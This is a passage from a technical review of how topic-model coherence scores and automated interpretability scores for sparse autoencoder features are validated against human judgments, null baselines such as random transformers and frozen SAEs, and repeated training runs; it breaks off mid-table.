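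Topics with higher automatic scores tended to have less familiar words (correlation −0.29). One D-VAE topic consisted of fungus terms such as "basidia" and "hyphae". Judges who knew the words gave it an average rating of 2.6, while the others gave it 2.1, so part of the disagreement came from the choice of judges. But when Hoyle and colleagues excluded judges who did not know the words, even the best automatic score produced a false difference about one time in six.

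### Specialist texts

Doogan and Buntine (2021), whom Hoyle and colleagues cite, found that a coherence score that works on one kind of text may not predict interpretability on another. They proposed judging a topic by whether people can label it easily and agree on the label.

*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) fitted six kinds of topic model, each with about 10, 25 and 50 topics, to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Five philosophy students did the intrusion task, so unfamiliar vocabulary should have mattered less than it did for crowdworkers. The automatic score, $C_v$, represents each top word by its NPMI with every word on the list and measures how closely that profile matches the whole list's. Two words can therefore count as related because they co-occur with the same words on the list, even if they rarely appear together.

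| Model | $C_v$ at the three sizes | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 0.72 to 0.80 | 69% |
| BERTopic | 0.52 to 0.62 | 90% |

Top2Vec had the best automatic score of the six models and the worst intrusion score. BERTopic had the best intrusion score and the second-worst automatic score. Some questions were harder because the intruder was close in meaning to the topic, but correcting for this did not change the order of the models. The percentages are rough because there were only five judges and the margins of error were wide, but the reversal at the top and bottom is large enough to take seriously.

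In the same study, an automatic score for topic diversity matched human judgments better. Topic diversity is the number of distinct words in all the topics' top-word lists, divided by the total number of places on those lists. Prouteau and colleagues showed five other students eight words and asked whether they came from one topic or two. Top2Vec, which had almost no repeated words, also did best on this task. Diversity may be easier to automate because overlap between lists is much closer to what the students judged than co-occurrence is to whether a topic makes sense.

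### Validated on one model, optimised by another

Hoyle and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. One is that some neural models reach NPMI values well above those in the 2014 study, and nobody had checked whether a higher value still meant a better topic in that range.

Choosing the setting with the highest automatic score also makes that score overstate its quality. Suppose a developer tries 164 settings and the correlation between a setting's automatic score and its true quality is 0.4. If both are normally distributed, the top-scoring setting will be about 2.7 standard deviations above average on the score but only about 1.1 on quality. The rest of its lead comes from whatever else raises the score, such as rare words. This gap grows as the developer tries more settings, even if the correlation stays the same.

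A third explanation is that some kinds of word embedding are mathematically close to a compressed table of pointwise mutual information, so a topic model that uses them may get good NPMI scores almost automatically, without describing the documents any better.

The evidence for this third explanation is mixed. ETM builds its topics from embeddings but had the lowest NPMI of Hoyle and colleagues' three models. Top2Vec fits the explanation better, because it picks each topic's words by how close their embeddings are to the centre of a group of documents. BERTopic uses embeddings only to group the documents and then ranks words by frequency, and its coherence scores were not high. So the risk probably depends on whether a model uses embeddings to choose the words that the formula scores.

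None of these studies isolates selection as the cause, which would require comparing models tuned for NPMI with the same models tuned for something else. But all three explanations imply that a score that has agreed with people in the past may stop doing so when the kind of model changes or when developers change what they optimise.

### Automated interpretation of SAE features

An SAE feature has no word list, so its automatic score has to start from a description. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used pipeline for this. It has three steps:

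1. Run the language model and its SAE over a large body of text, 10 million tokens in this case, and record where each feature fires.
2. Show a second language model, the explainer, 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate the feature, and have it write a short description.
3. Give the description and some new passages to a scorer, also a language model, and have it predict which passages activate the feature.

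The last step is called detection scoring. The typical settings listed in *Semantic Regexes* (2025) are 50 activating passages from across the range of activation strengths and 50 random ones, with five passages per call to the scorer. If the scorer accepts 45 of the activating passages and rejects 40 of the random ones, it is right 85 times out of 100, compared with about 50 for guessing.

An equal mix of passages lets the test use fewer passages, but in ordinary text a typical feature fires in fewer than 0.01 per cent of contexts, as Paulo and colleagues note. A scorer with the error rates in this example would accept 90 per cent of those rare passages and 20 per cent of everything else. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, only about one in 2,200 of the passages it accepted would actually activate the feature. A score of 0.85 therefore shows that the description carries some information about the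 feature, but not that anyone could use the description to find where the feature fires.

A related method, fuzzing, marks particular tokens in each passage, and the scorer decides whether the marks fit the description. Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. For example, a feature might fire on "the" only in legal documents but be described as "the word 'the'". The scorer does well in fuzzing because the marks in activating passages always fall on "the", but it can only guess in detection because nearly every English passage contains "the". Simulation, an older method that costs more to run, has the scorer predict the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

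People have checked these scores against human judgments, though less thoroughly than topic-model researchers checked coherence. Paulo and colleagues report that the scores correlate with human ratings at 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. On intrusion tests, which don't require a description of the feature, Paulo and Belrose found that a language model ranked 56 features in nearly the same order as they did. These figures are better than those Hoyle and colleagues found for NPMI, but they show only how well the scores order features. The history of NPMI suggests that someone should repeat the comparison for each new SAE design.

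### What changes when the judge is a language model

A language model processes the whole passage, while NPMI only counts words that occur together within a ten-word window. The model can probably also interpret words like "basidia", which removes one source of unfairly low scores. For the same reason, a high score doesn't guarantee that the people who will use the feature can understand it.

A low detection score is harder to interpret than a low NPMI because the feature may be incoherent, the explainer may have described it badly, or the scorer may have misapplied a good description. Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of examples alone can cause bad descriptions. Given only the strongest activations, the explainer often wrote precise descriptions that missed the feature's weaker activations. Given examples of every strength, it wrote some descriptions that were too vague to be useful.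 Features that never fire on the chosen text get no description or score, and in one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, 15 per cent never fired.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much automatic scores depend on the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the description. They scored roughly 250 features per experiment on two language models. For all four scores they tested, these choices together had a larger effect than the design of the SAE. For detection scores on the larger model, Apertus-8B, the corpus accounted for 50 per cent of the variance and SAE design for 11 per cent. Some of the corpus effect may be genuine, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores also changed between two general collections of web text, where this explanation is less convincing.

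Detection was the most stable of the four scores, but a feature's detection score still changed greatly from one draw of examples to the next. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, was 0.18 for detection on the smaller model, Pythia-160M, and 0.07 on Apertus-8B. The ten best features in one draw were hardly more likely than chance to be among the ten best in another.

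A standard formula shows how far averaging would help. If one draw has reliability $\rho$, the average of $n$ draws has reliability

$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or higher good. A researcher starting from 0.18 would need 5 draws to reach 0.5 and 14 to reach 0.75, while one starting from 0.07 would need 14 and 40. A list of an SAE's "most interpretable features" based on a single draw therefore depends mostly on luck.

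Test items can also reveal their answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. The program that built the tests put an average of 3.6 marks in passages where the feature did not fire and 1.9 in passages where it did. For 500 features of the small model GPT-2, a rule that only counted marks scored 0.969, while the language-model scorers averaged 0.838. This rule used the known number of marks in passages where the feature did not fire. A version without that information still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

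The test items are flawed, but that doesn't mean the scorers relied on the flaw. When Chen removed the cues from the items, the score hardly changed for the one stored scorer tested. Chen also didn't find that published rankings were wrong. But if a rule can score 0.97 without reading the description, a score of 0.84 is no evidence that the description is good. Chen suggests running such a rule on the same items, and also scoring each feature with another feature's description. In one simulation test, the average correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions clearly mattered in that test. Detection avoids the marking problem because its passages are unmarked.

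### Auditing the standard SAE benchmark

Automated interpretation is one of several scores in SAEBench, the suite that most researchers use to compare SAEs. In May 2026, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, put six of its evaluations through three kinds of test. Besides automated interpretation, they were:

- *Sparse probing*, which trains a simple classifier to recognise a concept, such as the language of a text, from only a few SAE features. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of 5.
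- *RAVEL*, which tries to change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others.
- *Spurious correlation removal (SCR)*, which starts from a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. It removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- *Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)*, which removes the features that matter most for recognising one profession and checks that the classifiers for other professions still work.

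Chanin first tested the evaluations for noise by running each one five times on the same SAE with different seeds, so any change in the score had to come from the evaluation. If the standard deviation over the five runs is $s$, the scores of two SAEs, each evaluated once, must differ by about $3.93s$ for the gap to be significant at the 95 per cent level. This threshold is $\sqrt{2} \times 2.78 \times s$, where $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for the noise in both scores and 2.78 allows for having only a rough estimate of $s$ from five runs.

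| Score | Average over five runs | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, "disentangle" part | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Suppose a new SAE scores 0.85 on automated interpretation and an old one scores 0.84. The gap of 0.01 is below the threshold of 0.016, so it may be only evaluation noise. By the same formula, averaging five runs for each SAE would lower the threshold to about 0.006. These thresholds come from one SAE with 65,000 features. Chanin advises recalculating them for other SAEs because the noise varied by up to a factor of two across the four tested.

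The small noise in automated interpretation is consistent with van der Ben and colleagues' results, because an SAE's average score can be precise even when the scores of its individual features are not. SAEBench averages over 1,000 features. If each feature's score varied by 0.1 from run to run, the average would vary by only about $0.1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.003$, close to the 0.004 that Chanin measured.

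### Telling similar SAEs apart

A score above the noise threshold can still mislead if it depends on the random seed used to train the SAE. For the second test, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, which learns smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one. The versions differed in one setting, and each had three training seeds. Chanin then split the variation in 34 scores into differences between versions, differences between seeds, and fluctuation during training.

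Only 7 of the 34 scores gave reliable evidence of a difference between versions. Four were basic measures of the SAE, such as reconstruction error and the share of features that still fire. The other three were sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five features, and the "disentangle" part of RAVEL. For automated interpretation, differences between versions accounted for 16 per cent of the variation, which Chanin counts as weak evidence. These shares of variation are imprecise because there were so few seeds.

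Researchers often compare SAEs that differ in only one setting. A gap of 0.03 in their automated interpretation scores is too large to come from the evaluation seed. But if each SAE was trained only once, the gap could come from either the new setting or a lucky training seed. Training each version several times would help separate the two.

Scores also agreed much better when the SAEs were very different. The average correlation between the rankings from different scores was 0.44 for four SAEs that differed in design and sparsity, compared with 0.08 for the four similar ones.

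### Comparing scores with known answers

For the third test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data from SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Sparse probing did fairly well. Its scores had a correlation of between 0.48 and 0.87 with recovery of the true directions when the concepts to recognise involved features that the SAEs had room to learn. But the score can hit a ceiling. On the simplest tasks with 16 features, almost every SAE was more than 99 per cent accurate, although recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

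Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. With 10 features removed, TPP's correlation with recovery was about zero (−0.03). SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 removed but −0.64 with 500 removed, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 removed, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a real language model, TPP scores for all four SAEs fell during training when the test removed 50 or more features, and SCR also fell in many cases.

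This test could not include automated interpretation because artificial data contain no text to describe, so there is no direct evidence that a higher score goes with better recovery of true features. The score depends only on when a feature fires. In another of Chanin's experiments, shuffling an SAE's decoder directions, so that each feature fired as before but pointed in some other feature's direction, left the automated interpretation score unchanged at 0.790. A researcher who wants to steer a model by adding a feature's direction to its activations therefore cannot use the score to check whether that direction is right. SCR, TPP and RAVEL scores all collapsed after the shuffle, so even the two rejected scores measure something that automated interpretation misses.

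### Do cost and scale justify automatic scores?

Cost is the strongest argument for automatic scores when every feature needs a description. Paulo and colleagues estimated that their pipeline could describe a million features for about $200. Hoyle and colleagues spent roughly $7 per topic. At that rate, judging the 49,152 features of Girrbach and Akata's text SAE would cost about $340,000.

The argument is much weaker for comparing two SAEs, because a sample of features is enough. If judges' accuracy varies between features with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 400 features from each SAE would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points in mean accuracy. At $7 a feature, that would cost about $2,800 per SAE. The real cost might be several times higher, because passages take longer to read than word lists, but a research group that trains large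 SAEs could probably afford it for its main result.

Scoring more features reduces only random error. Averaging over 1,000 features makes a score precise, but if the scorer systematically overrates one kind of feature, a larger sample keeps that bias and makes the wrong result look more certain. NPMI is an extreme case, because recomputing it with the same corpus and topics gives exactly the same number. Yet in Hoyle and colleagues' study, it showed a clear winner where the human judgements did not.

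A further defence is that automatic judges can compare models whose results take different forms. Zheng and colleagues needed this because ordinary topics consist of words, while theirs consist of SAE feature descriptions, which NPMI has no natural way to handle. They had a language model read a document and choose which of two topics described it better, and it consistently chose the topics built from SAE features. They could also have a language model summarise every topic in one sentence first, to give both kinds the same form. This makes the comparison fairer, though the judge might still favour topics built from another language model's fluent prose. Human judges could test for this bias by making a few hundred of the same choices.

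Chanin's results give some support for using automatic scores to rank very different models, since the scores agreed with each other more when the SAEs were further apart. But they can agree with each other without agreeing with people. In topic-model research, coherence scores failed in comparisons between very different models, LDA with D-VAE and Top2Vec with BERTopic. A large difference in score is easier to distinguish from noise, but when two models differ in kind, it is also more likely to reflect something other than quality. Checking scores against human judgements on one design is therefore weak evidence that they work on another, and a researcher comparing two designs needs human judgements on a sample of features from both.

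## Comparing scores with a model that has nothing to find

Even a high automated interpretation score, such as 0.85, means little until we know what an SAE would score if there were nothing to find. In a null comparison, researchers compute the same score in a situation where the structure of interest is absent, then compare the real score with the result. Intrusion tests have a built-in null, the success rate of pure guessing, but researchers have to construct one for most other scores.

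To build a null model, the researcher removes one kind of structure from the data or the model and keeps everything else as close to the original as possible. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores that arise without that structure. Deciding what to keep is difficult. Suppose someone randomly redistributes a corpus's words across its documents, fits LDA, and finds that topics from the real corpus are more coherent than topics from the shuffled one. This only shows that real documents are not random mixtures of words, which was already known. Beating a null is more informative when the null keeps more of the original, because such a null is harder to beat.

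### Checking one topic at a time

In *Bayesian Checking for Topic Models*, Mimno and Blei (2011) proposed testing topics against the topic model's own assumptions. They had tried the idea on 543,112 speeches from the British House of Commons between 1830 and 1891 in an earlier workshop paper, *Measuring Confidence in Temporal Topic Models with Posterior Predictive Checks*. LDA assumes that a topic has the same word probabilities wherever it appears. If that holds, historians can follow a topic through the decades without worrying that its vocabulary has changed.

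The speeches came in 305 volumes, each covering about three weeks. For each topic $k$, Mimno and Blei measured how strongly the choice of word $w$ depended on the volume $t$:

$$\mathrm{MI}(w,t\mid k)=\sum_{w,t}P(w,t\mid k)\,\log\frac{P(w,t\mid k)}{P(w\mid k)\,P(t\mid k)}.$$

This quantity, the mutual information, is zero if words and volumes are independent, but the value measured in any finite sample is above zero. If "iron" makes up 10 per cent of a topic and a volume contains 20 words from that topic, "iron" will be missing from about 12 per cent of such volumes and appear four or more times in another 13 per cent, by chance.

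The null model therefore keeps the number of words that each topic has in each volume and redraws the words themselves from the topic's overall distribution. Mimno and Blei made 100 such replications. With 300 topics, the replicated data had on average 81 per cent of the mutual information of the real data, so most of the real figure would appear even if no topic's vocabulary had changed. Chance doesn't explain the rest, since the real values were on average 80 standard deviations above the replicated ones. But with this much text, even a modest mismatch is easy to detect, so the size of the gap needs reporting along with its significance.

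The gap can also be broken down by word. In a topic about ships and the navy, "iron", "turret", "clads" and "wooden" contributed most to the gap, because the navy replaced its wooden ships with ironclads during the period. The topic is easy to read, but its word list averages over the fleets before and after that change.

A large gap in this check counts against the topic, because the null is the case where the model's assumption is true. Paulo and Belrose's test across activation strengths works the same way. Its null is a feature that means the same thing at every strength, so the judge's success counted against the features.

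AlSumait and colleagues (2009), in *Topic Significance Ranking of LDA Generative Models*, used a simpler method that didn't randomise anything. They defined three kinds of junk topic: one that spreads evenly over the vocabulary, one that copies the word frequencies of the whole corpus, and one that takes an equal share of every document. They then ranked topics by their distance from all three, which pushed vague, general-purpose topics toward the bottom. A similar ranking for SAEs would catch features that fire on almost everything, but neither ranking would catch a topic or feature that mixes two specific, unrelated subjects, because such a mixture is far from all three kinds of junk.

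### Stable groups in data without groups

Cancer researchers often divide patients into subtypes by consensus clustering, which clusters many random subsets of the data and records how often each pair of patients ends up together. If most pairs are either nearly always together or nearly always apart, the grouping is stable, and researchers had treated this as a sign that the subtypes are real. But Șenbabaoğlu and colleagues (2014) ran the method on simulated data with no separate groups and still obtained groups that appeared stable, as John, Watson and colleagues (2020) recount in *M3C*.

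This can happen when the patients form a single long, oval cloud of points. An algorithm that must produce two groups will usually cut the cloud across the middle, and it will make nearly the same cut on every subset. The cut is stable because the cloud is longer in one direction, even though it has no gap.

John and colleagues repeated the test on a single simulated cloud, dividing it into between two and ten groups. Their stability score was the proportion of ambiguous pairs, meaning pairs of points grouped together in some runs and apart in others. This proportion fell steadily as the number of groups rose, so the method selected ten groups for data that had one. Part of the reason is that with ten groups, most pairs are apart in nearly every run, whether or not the groups are real. A related method had the opposite bias and selected two.

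To fix this, they simulated datasets that have only one cluster but keep the correlations between genes, then compared the real stability with the simulated values for each number of groups. They applied this test to seven published datasets. In two of them, one on lupus and one on breast cancer, the original researchers had reported seven subtypes, but the test found no significant evidence of any (the lowest p-values were 0.15 and 0.27). The other five showed structure, though the best number of groups matched the published number in only one. A high p-value doesn't rule out subtypes, and a low one shows only that the data don't fit a single Gaussian cluster. Still, stability alone had not been good evidence for or against subtypes.

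Stability scores for SAE features need a null model for the same reason. Given two unrelated dictionaries of 49,152 random directions in 768 dimensions, a direction in one will have a best match in the other with a cosine similarity of about 0.15, because there are so many candidates. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares every stability score with the score for a random dictionary of this kind. After short training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoder directions from different seeds was still within 1.5 per cent of the random value. Longer training raised the agreement between directions, but agreement between the features' activations lagged behind.

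### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

For an interpretability method, an obvious null is a language model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model;
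- the model at step 0, with the random weights it had before training;
- a re-randomised model, in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replace each matrix of trained weights;
- a re-randomised model that keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input;
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of every token gets a fresh random vector as its input.

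They used TopK SAEs with 64 features per dimension and 32 active at once, and scored 100 features from each by fuzzing. The score was the chance that the scorer would rate a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The difference was clearer on small models, where the randomised versions scored relatively low. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues (2023), cited by Heap and colleagues, that automated interpretation separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one quite well. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. The scores therefore don't always fail to separate trained models from random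 ones, but they do fail on larger models of ordinary text, the setting that matters most for current practice.

Fuzzing scores also did not reliably reflect the quality of the SAE. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only two features per dimension and four active at once. Reconstruction was clearly worse than with the standard SAEs, but the interpretability scores were close. The scores did drop when they trained an SAE on one million tokens instead of a billion, especially in later layers, so automated interpretation can detect a badly undertrained SAE.

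### How token identity raises the score

A random transformer has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the input tokens. Every occurrence of "small" starts from the same embedding, and each layer adds its output to the running vector instead of replacing it, so the vectors for all occurrences share a component. An SAE can greatly reduce its reconstruction error by using a feature to represent that component. The explainer then receives passages in which "small" is always marked and writes a description that mentions size, which the scorer can easily use to predict where the feature activates.

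The control supports this explanation. It has all the trained weights but no consistent vector for any token, and it scores near chance. The randomised models score high with consistent token vectors and no trained weights. In this test, the score follows how consistent the token vectors are more closely than anything the model has learned.

Heap and colleagues also printed a few sampled features from the largest model. Each of the nine from the randomised versions fired on a single token in its three strongest examples, such as "trainers", "papers", "tasks" or "Stark". Some descriptions were much grander than the features. The "Stark" feature's examples included Starkville and Tony Stark, but its description referred to individuals or entities with authority over something.

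To measure how far a feature depends on single tokens, they calculated the entropy of its activation over tokens,

$$H=-\sum_{v} p_v\log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$ in its strongest examples. If one token accounts for everything, $H$ is 0, and if eight tokens share the activation equally, it is $\log 8\approx 2.08$. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Their features also scored worse the more tokens they fired on, whereas the trained model had some features that fired on many different tokens and still scored well. Averaging all the features into one score hides that group, which is the most interesting one.

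Token identity may be only part of the explanation. If an input is a sparse combination of directions, $x=Dz$, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$. The directions change but the sparse code $z$ stays the same, so random weights can pass on sparse structure that was already in the text. In toy experiments, small random networks also made their outputs look sparser than their inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these two effects matters more in real transformers.

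A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarised the replies of several interpretability researchers as saying that these results are valid but that the automated interpretation pipeline partly explains them. That seems right. The passages that should not activate a feature are usually random text, so a description that names the right token is enough to reject almost all of them. A harder test would use passages that contain the token that most strongly activates the feature but don't activate it. If there are no such passages, the researcher has found a token detector and can label it as one.

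### Freezing parts of the SAE at random values

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did the reverse in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first posted in February 2026. They kept the trained language model and stopped parts of the SAE from learning. They built three baselines:

- *Frozen decoder.* The decoder directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns which of them to use for each input.
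- *Soft-frozen decoder.* Each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.
- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder directions stay random, which largely fixes the inputs that activate each feature. The activation thresholds and the decoder still learn.

The experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 features on one layer of Llama-3-8B, all trained on the same 500 million tokens. In the main comparisons, a baseline scored 0.87 against a fully trained SAE's 0.90 on automated interpretation (detection scoring on 200 features), 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing with RAVEL.

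These pairs don't all come from the same baseline. The probing figure belongs to the frozen decoder and the editing figure to the soft-frozen decoder. The fuller results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, look less uniform:

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
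| Probing, 1 feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, 5 features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every row. Across all the models and designs compared, with three seeds each, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 tests of explained variance, 21 of 30 tests of one-feature probing and 20 of 30 tests of causal editing. With so few seeds, the remaining tests may have lacked the power to detect a difference, so it is too strong to say that the baselines "match" the trained SAE overall.

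The gaps are nonetheless small for scores that people cite as evidence of real features. The difference between 0.69 and 0.72 is below Chanin's noise threshold of 0.035 for one-feature probing, which came from an SAE on the same layer of the same model. The fully trained SAE covers only about a tenth of the distance from the frozen decoder's score to a perfect 1 with one feature, and about a quarter with five, so training seems to help more when probing uses several features.

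RAVEL's editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama seems to have failed in training, since it explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On Llama and on the later Gemma layer, every SAE scored between about 0.48 and 0.53. The baselines are close to the trained SAEs there mainly because none of them edits well, so the comparison on layer 12 is the informative one.

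### What a partly frozen SAE can still learn

A natural objection is that these baselines are not random models, since a frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn when each feature fires. Sparse probing uses only these firing patterns, and Chanin's shuffling experiment showed that the same is true of automated interpretation. High scores for a frozen decoder on these two tests are therefore weak evidence about whether the SAE has learned meaningful firing patterns.

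The frozen encoder is the better null for that purpose, and training clearly improves on it. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. The fully trained SAE was also significantly better at probing and editing on layer 12. It is still surprising that a random projection with a learned threshold yields any features that a language model can describe well. The token identity effect that Heap and colleagues found may partly explain this.

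The 0.8 limit in the soft-frozen decoder raises a different problem. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. If $d_0$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it, the decoder can learn

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u .$$

The resulting direction has a cosine of 0.6 with $u$, which training can set freely. Without training, even the best of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with a given target in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary true direction lying within the 0.8 limit of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out a close match with the true direction, but not a partial one. A cosine of 0.6 is higher than the average of 0.49 that an unrestricted BatchTopK SAE reached on artificial data.

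They also tried tighter limits. Setting those results beside the fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start shows how each score depends on the freedom to learn:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing, 1 feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | any | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
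| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The causal editing score falls slowly as the directions are given less freedom to change, then sharply when they are frozen. This suggests that editing depends on learned directions, but that a small learned component is enough. The probing score barely changes between the limited and frozen versions, as we would expect of a score that depends on the encoder.

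Korznikov and colleagues still give a reason to take the soft-frozen decoder seriously. In one ordinary SAE, explained variance had already reached 0.80 after 5 per cent of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions were still near their random starts. Most of the reconstruction in normal training therefore comes from small adjustments to random directions. We can't tell from any of these scores whether the later, larger movements bring the directions closer to something real.

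### A weak score is not a worthless SAE

If a trained SAE and a crippled one get the same score, the score may not be sensitive enough to detect a real difference between them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* moved toward this view in revision. Its February abstract suggested that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version concludes that current metrics cannot certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and calls the findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues likewise say they aren't claiming that SAEs find no more in trained models than in random ones.

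The experiments support only the narrower conclusion. That conclusion is still uncomfortable for SAE researchers, because the affected scores had been a large part of the evidence that SAEs work. In a separate test with artificial data in the same paper, most SAE designs missed most of the true features, which is more direct evidence against the SAEs themselves.

A null can also help separate blunt scores from misleading ones. Chanin's artificial data had 16,384 true features, but the SAEs had room for only 4,096, so Chanin included tasks about rare features that the SAEs were not expected to learn. On these tasks, a score should have little relation to how well an SAE recovered the features it did have room for. One-feature probing met this expectation, with a correlation of 0.01 on tasks about single missing features and 0.70 on tasks about single features within the SAE's range. For TPP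 with 100 features removed, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.46. Probing is therefore blunt but still informative about the SAE, whereas TPP seems to respond to something else.

### Which null answers which question

Each null removes something different, so a researcher has to choose one that fits the claim.

| What the null removes | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in a topic's vocabulary between documents | Topic sizes and overall word probabilities | Does one word list describe the topic everywhere? |
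| Separate groups in the data | Correlations between variables | Could the method find stable groups where none exist? |
| Any relation between two dictionaries | Their width and dimension | Do two runs agree more than random directions would? |
| Everything the language model learned | Architecture and consistent token vectors | Does the score depend on learned computation? |
| Learned encoder directions | Learned thresholds and decoder | Does the score depend on learned firing patterns? |
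| Learned decoder directions | A fully trained encoder | Does the score depend on the directions themselves? |

Someone who wants to label features for monitoring a model should compare them with a frozen encoder and with a randomised language model, since the claim is about when features fire and why. The frozen decoder is more relevant for steering, where the direction matters. Running all three baselines takes a moderate amount of computing at this scale, about a day and a half on one GPU, since each SAE in the frozen-baseline experiments took about 12 hours. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the baselines on the same data and settings as the SAE under test, using several seeds where possible, and examining the gap between SAE and baseline separately for each score. The frozen decoder also needs a good random start. When they drew its directions to follow the correlations in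 real activations, it explained 57 per cent of the variance on layer 12 of Gemma, compared with 43 per cent for evenly spread directions, so the evenly spread version is easier for an SAE to beat.

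## Measuring whether topics and features return in a new run

A topic can be perfectly readable and still vanish when someone fits the model again. To check for this, researchers repeat the training and compare the results. The procedure has the same four steps for topic models and SAEs:

1. Train the model again, several times if possible, with a new random seed each time.
2. Match the topics or features of one run with those of another. Their order is arbitrary, so topic 7 in one run may be topic 31 in the next.
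3. Score how similar the two members of each match are.
4. Summarise the scores, for example as an average or as the share of matches above a threshold.

Every step involves a choice, and different choices can give very different figures for the same two runs. Hosseiny Marani and Baumer's 2023 survey of 45 papers, *A Review of Stability in Topic Modeling*, lists twelve measures of similarity or stability for topic models alone.

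### What stays the same between runs

SAE researchers often train every run on the same data, in the same order and with the same settings, changing only the random starting weights. This isolates the effect of those weights, but it is a lenient test of whether features return. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* and point out that a shared data order probably makes features easier to match.

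Reshuffling the training data makes the test harder, and drawing a new sample of texts makes it harder still, because a feature then has to reappear when the data it is learned from changes. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) varied both the texts and the random fit of LDA on simulated data, and found that the fits agreed more closely with each other than with the topics that had generated the data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared SAEs trained on different data distributions. Low agreement in such a test could simply mean that the datasets differ in content.

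Runs can also share a random seed by accident. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the Google DeepMind team told them every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed. Some of the agreement between layers may therefore come from the shared seed.

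### Comparing two topics

Suppose two runs of LDA each produce a genetics topic with these top ten words:

| Run | Top ten words, most probable first |
|---|---|
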